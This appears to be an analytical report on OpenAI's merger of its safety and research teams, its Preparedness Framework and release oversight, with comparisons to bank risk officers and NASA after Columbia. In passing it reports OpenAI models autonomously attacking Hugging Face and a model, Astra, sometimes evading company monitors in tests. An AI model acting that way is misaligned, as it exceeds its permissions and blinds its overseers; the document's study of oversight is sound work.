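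OpenAI's argument is much more convincing for staff who change models than for staff who evaluate them. Someone who wants to rewrite a grader needs the agreement of whoever runs the training. Someone measuring whether a finished model could help build a weapon mainly needs access, computing power and time. It is risky to rely on a manager who also wants the model released to provide these. Neither Chen nor Brockman drew this distinction publicly, and the July change put both kinds of staff under Glaese.

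## The case for a safety chain separate from research

Critics of the merger object mainly to the conflict of interest it creates. A tester who finds a problem in a nearly finished model now works under managers who also want the model finished. Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, so she can settle a dispute between the two before Altman or the board hears about it.

The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a biologist on Jain's staff wants two more weeks to test whether a model could help someone make a virus, while the researchers think the existing results are good enough. If safety and research have separate heads who can't agree, both go to the chief executive, who learns that the company's experts disagree about the risk. If the two groups share a head, she listens to both sides, concludes that the results are good enough, and reports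 that the model is ready. She may be right, but nobody above her knows that the biologist objected or has a reason to check.

Ambiguous results make the problem worse. A test might show that novices did slightly better with the model than without it, but the difference could be due to chance. A manager who has been promising the model for months will find it easier to accept chance as the explanation, and may not notice doing so.

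### Facts and assumptions

The argument has five steps, and only some of them are known facts about OpenAI.

1. *One executive answers for both safety and research.* This is a fact, as Zeff reported, although it is unclear how much of research Glaese runs.
2. *That executive gains more from progress than from caution.* This is an assumption. OpenAI has not published how it judges or pays Glaese or Chen. It is plausible, because a launch brings visible revenue, while nobody can easily take credit for a disaster that didn't happen.
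3. *She can settle a dispute without telling anyone above her.* This is very likely true of everyday disputes, such as how long a test should run. It is less likely for a decision to release a dangerous model, which the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to review.
4. *Staff who lose the dispute will let it drop.* This is an assumption about people, and it probably holds for some of them and not others.
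5. *A separate head of safety would take the dispute higher and sometimes win.* This is also an assumption, and OpenAI's own history gives it mixed support. When Murati was settling such disputes as chief technology officer, staff still got only nine days to test GPT-4o.

There is a good reply to the second step. In any company, someone has to weigh safety against progress, and at OpenAI the alternative to Glaese or Chen is Altman, who is preparing to take the company public. Glaese's background is in alignment, so she may well be more cautious than he is, and she is better able to understand a technical warning. It is therefore doubtful that the merger will lead to worse decisions on average. But this reply doesn't answer the worry about information, because even a cautious manager makes mistakes, and other people can catch them only if they know there was a disagreement.

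Each extra manager between a specialist and Altman could reduce the share of serious warnings that reach him. Suppose, for illustration, that each manager recognizes and passes on nine in ten. With only Heidecke in between, 90 percent of the warnings would reach Altman. With Heidecke and Chen, 81 percent would, and with Jain, Glaese and Chen, about 73 percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a warning that convinces one manager is likely to convince the next. Managers also stop false alarms, which would otherwise take up the chief executive's time.

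### Three kinds of independence

"Independence" can refer to who manages the head of safety, to who controls the team's money, computing power and pay, or to whether the team can take a dispute past its managers. A team can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

The merger changed who manages the head of safety. In August 2025, The Verge's newsletter *The power shift inside OpenAI* listed Chen and Heidecke among the people it expected to report directly to Altman. If OpenAI adopted that arrangement, the heads of research and safety were equals, and a dispute between them went straight to the chief executive. Heidecke probably lost that position in March 2026, so critics of the merger are objecting partly to something OpenAI did four months earlier with much less publicity.

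The published parts of Chen's memo don't mention budgets, and it is unknown whether the merger changed who controls resources. Managers usually have a say in pay and promotion, so Glaese probably has a say in Jain's. She may also divide computing power between safety tests and alignment experiments, and the tests would then compete with the field she made her career in. But she may get more computing power from Chen than Jain could alone. A separate reporting line would solve only part of this problem, because employees who hold shares in a company about to go public have a reason to want a successful launch, whoever manages them.

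The merger may have made it harder to take a dispute past a manager, although no report says that OpenAI closed any route for doing so, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee both still exist. When safety had its own head, a tester who objected to a researcher's decision could expect support from their own boss, whose job included taking the matter higher. Now, if Glaese sides with the researchers, the tester has to take the dispute past the person who runs safety.

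That takes some courage, and events in the autumn probably made it harder. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling information.

### Reactions in July and August

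There was little public criticism of the merger, and most of it was anonymous. The Next Web attributed the objection about independence to "critics" without naming any, and neither WIRED nor Gizmodo quoted a former employee, policy researcher or watchdog group on the subject. The scarcity of criticism is poor evidence that OpenAI's critics approved of the merger, because eleven days after the news broke, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which gave them a much bigger subject.

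The most direct attack came from aidatumpoint, whose author is unnamed. The commentary treats the merger as OpenAI's response to misbehavior by GPT-5.6 that Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, had pointed out publicly. The author thought OpenAI should have slowed its releases, and complained that it had instead moved safety "further from the decisions that govern the release cadence". Chen claimed nearly the opposite, that safety teams would be involved earlier and more directly. They may both be right about different decisions. Glaese is probably closer than Heidecke was to decisions about training, but the safety teams are further than they used to be from Altman, who has the final say on launch dates.

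The same commentary overreaches when it claims that departing safety leaders have all blamed a structure that doesn't match OpenAI's mission. Heidecke has given no public reason for leaving. Axios counted the head of safety's exit among the summer's departures, which an unnamed source told it people saw as a "long-overdue clearing" of weak leaders. The source did not single out Heidecke, and anonymous praise for a purge deserves some suspicion, but leaders can leave for reasons other than protest.

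Gizmodo's generous reading was that the industry is immature, so the points at which a company needs safety work keep changing. Its less generous reading was that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, though it said there was no direct evidence for this.

In August the criticism turned to Preparedness. TNW argued that a named team had been responsible for saying that a model had become dangerous, so regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold that team to account. It asked whether anyone would still have "the standing to say so out loud". OpenAI replied that the specialists all report to Jain. That makes clear that Jain is responsible for the work, but leaves open how much weight Jain's objections carry with Glaese and Chen.

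TNW also offered some evidence against its own worry. In early August, about a month after the merger, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Evidently, someone in the new structure could get a model delayed. OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it could have been Jain's staff, Chen or Altman.

Leike is the only prominent former employee in this coverage. His reported remark to the Financial Times was about Preparedness and OpenAI's priorities, and its wording is so close to what he wrote in 2024 that the newspaper may have been quoting his old post.

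### Leike's resignation statement

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn, and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He also said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed for crucial research. He ended by asking his former colleagues to act with appropriate seriousness and said he believed they could make the necessary change in culture.

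Leike complained about priorities and resources, and did not ask for a different reporting line. The word "processes" could include how OpenAI decided on releases, but he didn't say who should have made those decisions. People who cite his statement against the merger are using it as evidence about OpenAI's character more than about its reporting structure.

The experience of his team, Superalignment, is more useful evidence, and it weakens both sides' arguments. The chief scientist was one of the team's two leaders, which put it about as close to the top of research as a safety team could be, yet it still didn't get the computing power it was promised. This counts against the hope that a powerful research executive will protect safety work. But a separate management chain wouldn't have helped either, unless it had a budget that the rest of the company couldn't take.

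OpenAI has also neglected people outside that team. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that those who mainly thought about AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". AGI Readiness and Preparedness both still had their own heads then. The best reply to the critics is that separating safety from research guarantees only that someone can object, because a company can listen to an independent team and then ignore it, or bring it in too late to change anything.

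Another old worry is that companies break up teams that criticize them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern familiar from Meta and Google, in which idealistic employees speak out and the company dissolves their team in a reorganization, then announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The merger doesn't fit this pattern well, because OpenAI kept safety systems as an organization with a head, and there is no public sign that Heidecke's staff had been speaking out beforehand. The division of Preparedness a few weeks later fits somewhat better.

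### Formal powers and outside checks

Some commentators think the organization chart is the wrong thing to argue about. Tom's Guide, writing about Bakalar's departure in August, put more weight on whether safety staff have the independence and authority to slow a company down than on whether it has a "safety team". A head of safety who reports to Glaese could still be effective with a written right to delay a launch, while one who reports to Altman without that right can only try to persuade him.

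Others want oversight from outside the company. In January 2026, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for external audits of frontier models. Fortune (2026) summed up the idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework". On this view, moving safety staff from one executive to another does not solve the main problem, which is that every executive at OpenAI works for the company whose models they are judging.

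The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) made a similar case in a September letter to Altman about the Hugging Face attack, though he did not mention the merger. He called for mandatory independent audits, which one of his bills would require. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The answers would be more useful than most of the debate about reporting lines. If the committee learned of the breaches late, or the company ignored its advice, then the formal route past management was failing, and restoring Heidecke's old position would not be enough to fix it.

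When outside checks are voluntary, auditors can depend on the company much as an internal team does. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation by METR and Redwood, another outside research group, and gave them data from only one week of the models' activity. A law could require fuller access, but auditors would still need help from employees who know which records matter and can say so without a manager's permission.

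## Who can delay or stop a release at OpenAI

No one on OpenAI's safety teams had the formal power to stop a release before the merger, so the merger could not take it away. Under the company's published rules, staff test a model, a committee of their colleagues gives advice, and Altman or someone he chooses makes the decision. A committee of the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI can overrule that decision. The two sides disagree about whether testers and advisers who now work under Glaese can still persuade Altman or the board to hold back a dangerous model.

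The rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9, so version 2 is probably still in force.

### Thresholds and safeguards

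The framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one that reaches Critical creates a danger with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon.

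OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before staff use it on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Version 2 of the framework does not specify any, because OpenAI expected to update it before one of its models reached Critical.

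The word "sufficiently" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI never stated how sure it had to be, which makes the framework a weak commitment. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the framework provides no way to decide whether 91.5 percent is enough, or how much the other safeguards have to make up for the rest.

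OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, reviews each model twice. At the first review, it reads a report on what the model can do and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group then reads a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI tells the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", even though the group's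 main purpose is to disrupt things when necessary.

The group only advises. The framework gives the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates. That person can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. The group's members therefore cannot block a launch by refusing to finish a review. Leadership also appoints the members and the chair to one-year terms.

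The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

Neither the head of safety systems nor the head of Preparedness has their own vote in this process. The framework mentions a "safety organization leader" only once, as someone who oversees the rules with the Safety Advisory Group. That leader was presumably Heidecke in April 2025 and is now either Jain or Glaese.

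### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI did not name the group's members in the framework. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months. The spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who researches alignment at OpenAI, was co-leading the group by August 2026. He co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* with Jain, Heidecke and Glaese. It is unclear when he took the post, who the other co-leader was, or whether Agarwal was still chair when leaving OpenAI in July.

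OpenAI has not published who manages the members in their ordinary jobs. Barak probably answers to Glaese, and through her to Chen, because alignment was already her department before the merger. The other members may not, because the group is supposed to draw on several parts of the company. It may well include people from security or product teams, who probably answer to Brockman.

If Barak does report to Glaese, he is in an awkward position, because he has to judge whether safeguards built by her staff are good enough for a model that her superiors want to release. She presumably cannot remove him from the group, since that is up to Altman or his designee, but she probably has a say in his pay and his next job. Since the merger, she has also managed the people whose safeguards the group reviews.

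### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee at first included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. A year later, Kolter said the committee considered ordinary harms, such as a chatbot damaging people's mental health, as well as catastrophic ones, according to Fortune (2025).

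The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who criticized the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The table shows the group's verdicts on the commitments that matter most for release decisions.

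| Commitment | Verdict in September 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the charter, but incidents such as the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on whether OpenAI follows it |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
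| The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had asked for delays |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | There is no public sign of any staff dedicated to oversight |
| Within a year, a second director besides Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not named one |

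Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman is the best evidence that anyone at OpenAI can hold back a model against management's wishes. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody pushed back. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and all the delays happened before the merger.

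The finding on profits is weaker than it looks, because the critics inferred from the company's accidents that its directors might be neglecting the mission, and accidents can also happen under careful directors. The critics' point about staff is stronger. The committee's members are part-time directors, and if they have no investigators of their own, they depend on managers to tell them what is going wrong. It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, and therefore what the committee has the right to approve.

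OpenAI seems to have met the last commitment in the table soon after the review. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he can probably follow a technical dispute without a manager to explain it. He kept a post at the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

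The other three directors Fortune named in 2024 sit on both boards, and D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. If they are all still on the committee, most of its members have duties to the company they oversee.

The rule about ignoring profits applies to directors, including Altman when he acts as one. It is unclear whether it also applies when he approves a launch as chief executive. The rule does not cover Glaese, Chen or Jain, who can legally consider revenue when they decide how much testing is enough.

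In May 2026, OpenAI published a further set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Under the California law, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, because it omits the promise to stop development at Critical and does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may intend to keep following the stricter rules, but if the critics have read the newer document correctly, the company could bypass the Safety Advisory Group without risking a fine under the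 California law.

### A hypothetical model at the High threshold

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is unusually good at biology and wants to sell it. The table lists the framework's steps for that model and marks those handled by people who report up to Glaese and Chen. OpenAI has not published who writes the two reports, so those entries are inferences from what each team does.

| Step | What happens | Who does it | In the research chain? |
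|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Automated tests put the model slightly above the score that suggests High capability | Biology specialists under Jain | Yes |
| 2. Capabilities Report | Staff write up the results and anything that affects their meaning | Probably the same specialists | Yes |
| 3. Threshold | The group decides that the model is High | Safety Advisory Group | Barak probably; others unknown |
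| 4. Safeguards | Staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring | Safety systems, with researchers | Yes |
| 5. Safeguards Report | Staff estimate how well the safeguards work and what risk remains | Probably safety systems | Yes |
| 6. Advice | The group recommends two more weeks of tests | Safety Advisory Group | Barak probably; others unknown |
| 7. Decision | Leadership accepts the advice or releases the model anyway | Altman or his designee | Not if Altman decides |
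| 8. Oversight | The committee lets the decision stand, requires more safeguards or halts the release | Safety and Security Committee | No |

Until March 2026, safety staff reported to Altman without going through Chen, so most of this work happened outside the research chain. The research chain now produces nearly all the evidence, but the final decision and the power to overrule it remain outside that chain. It is not publicly known whether Altman has designated anyone to decide for him. If he chose Chen, the research chain would control every step below the board.

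Control over the evidence matters most when a result is close. If the model had scored slightly below the threshold in step 1, the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended no further action, and there would have been no Safeguards Report. The framework limits how far testers can skew the result by requiring them to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings, and to treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. But someone still has to choose the questions and set the passing score.

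Suppose a biologist on Jain's staff thinks the tests missed something, and Glaese disagrees. The reports have to mention notable limitations, but the framework does not require them to record dissent. The biologist can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation and, if the objection is missing, complain through OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns. This gives the biologist a way around a manager, but it would be hard to use, because the biologist would be challenging the head of both safety and research shortly before a launch.

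A one-line rule requiring the reports to include any specialist's written objection would solve much of this problem, whoever Jain reports to. The Safety Advisory Group could then ask for deeper tests, and Kolter's committee could see that the experts had disagreed.

### Had OpenAI's models already crossed the line?

In July 2026, critics argued that OpenAI had failed to apply its own highest threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had just carried out the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Several experts thought the attack looked Critical, in which case the company should have halted development, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

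A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models qualified on a plain reading, since they had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough to meet the "all severity levels" requirement.

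That doubt affects only the first definition. Under the second, the dispute is whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. The framework defines neither term, so its wording doesn't settle the question, though the critics had a reasonable case.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

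OpenAI had a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the required safeguards against misbehavior by the model. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. The framework's wording favors the critics, because it mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the danger but lists the safeguards for large-scale internal use without that condition. OpenAI would also have difficulty using the same defense for models that reportedly spent days on an attack.

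OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to a different model, Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on September 1, after the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. The company called Astra the first model it had designated Critical and wrote that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. This implies that OpenAI did not consider the models that carried out the attack Critical, but the announcement did not explain why.

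The framework had some effect. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. But it continued smaller-scale work on Astra, which seems to conflict with the rule to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising protections that the framework should have set out in advance. This is a fair criticism of the framework, though improvising was more cautious than ignoring the threshold.

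OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its instructions, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged the model safe enough. Under the framework, Altman or his designee was responsible for that judgment, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Neither of the two September posts reports what the group recommended or whether Kolter's committee reviewed the release, so the Astra decision gives neither side good evidence about the merger's effects.

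### Altman's promise to outside evaluators

Outside testing is optional under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses it when it thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available, and the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes external assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's safety claims.

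On September 12, 2026, Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to bring in independent evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported that day in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

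OpenAI's November 16 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this sounded a lot like contract work.

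Unlike ordinary employees, the assessors mostly can't message someone at OpenAI to ask what went wrong. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none had access to the company's Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

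The publication terms are better. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

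Mowshowitz welcomed the program, since no one had forced OpenAI to start it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling different commitments, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge. He hoped it would be a first step, and the word "phase" in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it may be.

The reported terms let assessors investigate and publish, but not delay a launch. Assessors could still help Kolter's committee, which can delay one and apparently lacks investigators. Someone like the biologist who lost an argument with Glaese would often be the most useful person for them to meet. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI finds out about the approach before the two can talk properly, unless the biologist is already on the approved list.

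## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and other AI companies

The best statistical evidence on whether a safety team's place in a company affects results comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer has roughly the same job as a head of safety, which is to notice when colleagues who may earn more if nobody stops them are taking dangerous risks. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested hundreds of these officers at once.

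### Banks in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how US banks were organized in 2006 with how their shares performed between July 2007 and December 2008. The main sample had 372 banks, but data on reporting lines covered only 85, most of them fairly large. Shares in those 85 lost 26 percent on average. The table gives the differences between groups after adjusting for bank size, capital, lending and other features.

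| Chief risk officer reported to | Banks | Share return | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 points higher | 10 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Neither | 72 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

The differences are large and statistically significant, but they come from only thirteen banks. If one bank in a group of six did 60 points worse for an unrelated reason, such as a bad bet on Florida condominiums, the group's average would fall by 10 points.

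The bottom row also suggests that a higher reporting line isn't always safer. Most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief. Yet the mixed group of 72 did better than the banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, even though all six of those officers were senior enough to sit on their bank's executive board. Aebi and colleagues think the chief executive's interest in growth interfered with risk management. They recommend putting the risk officer and the chief executive at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board, and accept that this may reduce profits in normal years.

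Cautious banks could produce the same pattern even if risk officers had no influence. Directors who dislike risk might turn down risky mortgages and also have the risk officer report to them directly. Their bank would come through a crisis well, but copying its reporting line at a reckless bank might change nothing. Aebi and colleagues measured each bank's structure before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But they acknowledged that they had no valid statistical method for ruling out a hidden common cause such as caution.

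Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, went further in trying to separate the two. They studied 72 bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of US banking assets at the end of 2007, over the years 1995 to 2010. Their index of risk management has six parts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer had executive rank
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
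- the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The index therefore measures the officer's standing and the board's attention, but not whom the officer reported to.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 percent of trading days. It was 4.7 percent in a typical year. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had a tail risk of about 4.4 percent in one version of the analysis and 4.1 percent in another, a useful but modest reduction.

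The second version compares each bank with itself in other years, so the result can't come from some banks always being more cautious than others. This matters because banks seem to have lasting habits. Those that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not improve it more than other banks did.

A bank's attitude to risk can still change, for instance if a new chief executive hires a strong risk officer and sells the worst loans in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from the average rise between 1998 and 2000 at *other* banks of similar size. If a bank strengthened its controls because its peers did, a change in its own attitude was less of a factor. The predicted part of the index was also associated with lower tail risk. Banks of similar size may also be alike in other ways, such as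 the kinds of business they do, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They concluded only that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result.

They also split the index in two. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither half of the index had a clear effect on its own. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, found that banks performed better after their boards adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

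Strong risk controls were associated with higher bank share returns only in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, so a bank chief executive looking at the share price in 2005 would have seen little reason to listen to the risk officer.

### What investigators found after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 82 seconds after launch. NASA had separate safety offices, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why they did so little.

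Funding was much of the answer. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office whose head would report directly to the agency's administrator. NASA created one that July, but the safety staff at its field centers still got most of their funds from the programs they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, complained about this in 1990, but NASA did not fix it. The arrangement lasted more than sixteen years, with the shuttle program deciding how much safety work to "buy".

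One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle program on safety and also ran the safety review before each launch for headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this official had to give an independent assessment of their own work.

During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the wing was dangerous without pictures. Emails in which engineers shared their worries never reached the managers running the mission. Staff cut a 40-minute briefing on the damage to three minutes for the managers' meeting, and the safety personnel involved in the discussions were "largely silent".

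The board recommended two separate reforms. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained the principle in a news report by Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The first reform was for NASA to set up an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would control technical standards, decide on every exception to them and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The second was to give NASA's headquarters safety office its own budget and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

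### What NASA did next

NASA (2004) reported that by early 2004 it had set up an engineering and safety center that did independent tests and reviews across the agency. But the technical authority was still being planned that January, and the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), a panel NASA had convened to check its progress, thought the authority was far from ready to be evaluated. The board had asked for a detailed plan for the authority before the next flight, along with annual reports to Congress, so NASA could meet the condition before anyone knew whether the authority worked.

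Kestenbaum (2005) reported that the panel ruled NASA had completed 12 of 15 recommended improvements before Discovery flew in July 2005. The panel's cochair, Richard Covey, thought NASA was handling risk appropriately. But in the *Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members, including Crippen and Daniel, warned that the item-by-item verdicts might make NASA seem to have accomplished more than it had. Members also said that some of the problems behind the Columbia accident had recurred.

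The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and no more crews died. This is weak evidence that the shuttle became safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three even if nothing had improved.

NASA still has a technical authority, and its outside safety panel still worries that staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets will weaken oversight. The panel's report for 2025 lists four requirements, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting commitment from leaders. Only the first is strictly about structure.

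A more recent failure supports the same conclusion. In 2024 Boeing's new Starliner capsule developed propulsion problems in orbit while taking two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA sent the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned on another spacecraft in March 2025, according to NASA. An independent investigation blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). NASA put the flight in the same class of mishap as the loss of Columbia. Returning the capsule empty was cautious, but two decades of formal reform had not prevented the problems that made it necessary.

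### When separation leaves safety staff out

The Columbia report also supports part of Chen's argument for integration. NASA had separated system safety engineering, the study of how a whole design might fail, from mainstream engineering. The investigators found that the safety engineers had too little influence to affect the design. They wrote that when safety staff object in a meeting, the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". An OpenAI tester who first sees a model in its final week would be at a similar disadvantage.

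The engineers studying the foam strike on Columbia had the right expertise and good leaders, but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the most compelling reason for the poor communication. More direct access to those managers would probably have helped the engineers more than greater independence.

The same investigators were wary, however, of embedding inspectors in the teams they check. The Kennedy Space Center had moved its quality inspectors into the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch. The investigators warned that the move made inspectors more dependent on the shuttle program and could make them too "familiar" with the work they were checking.

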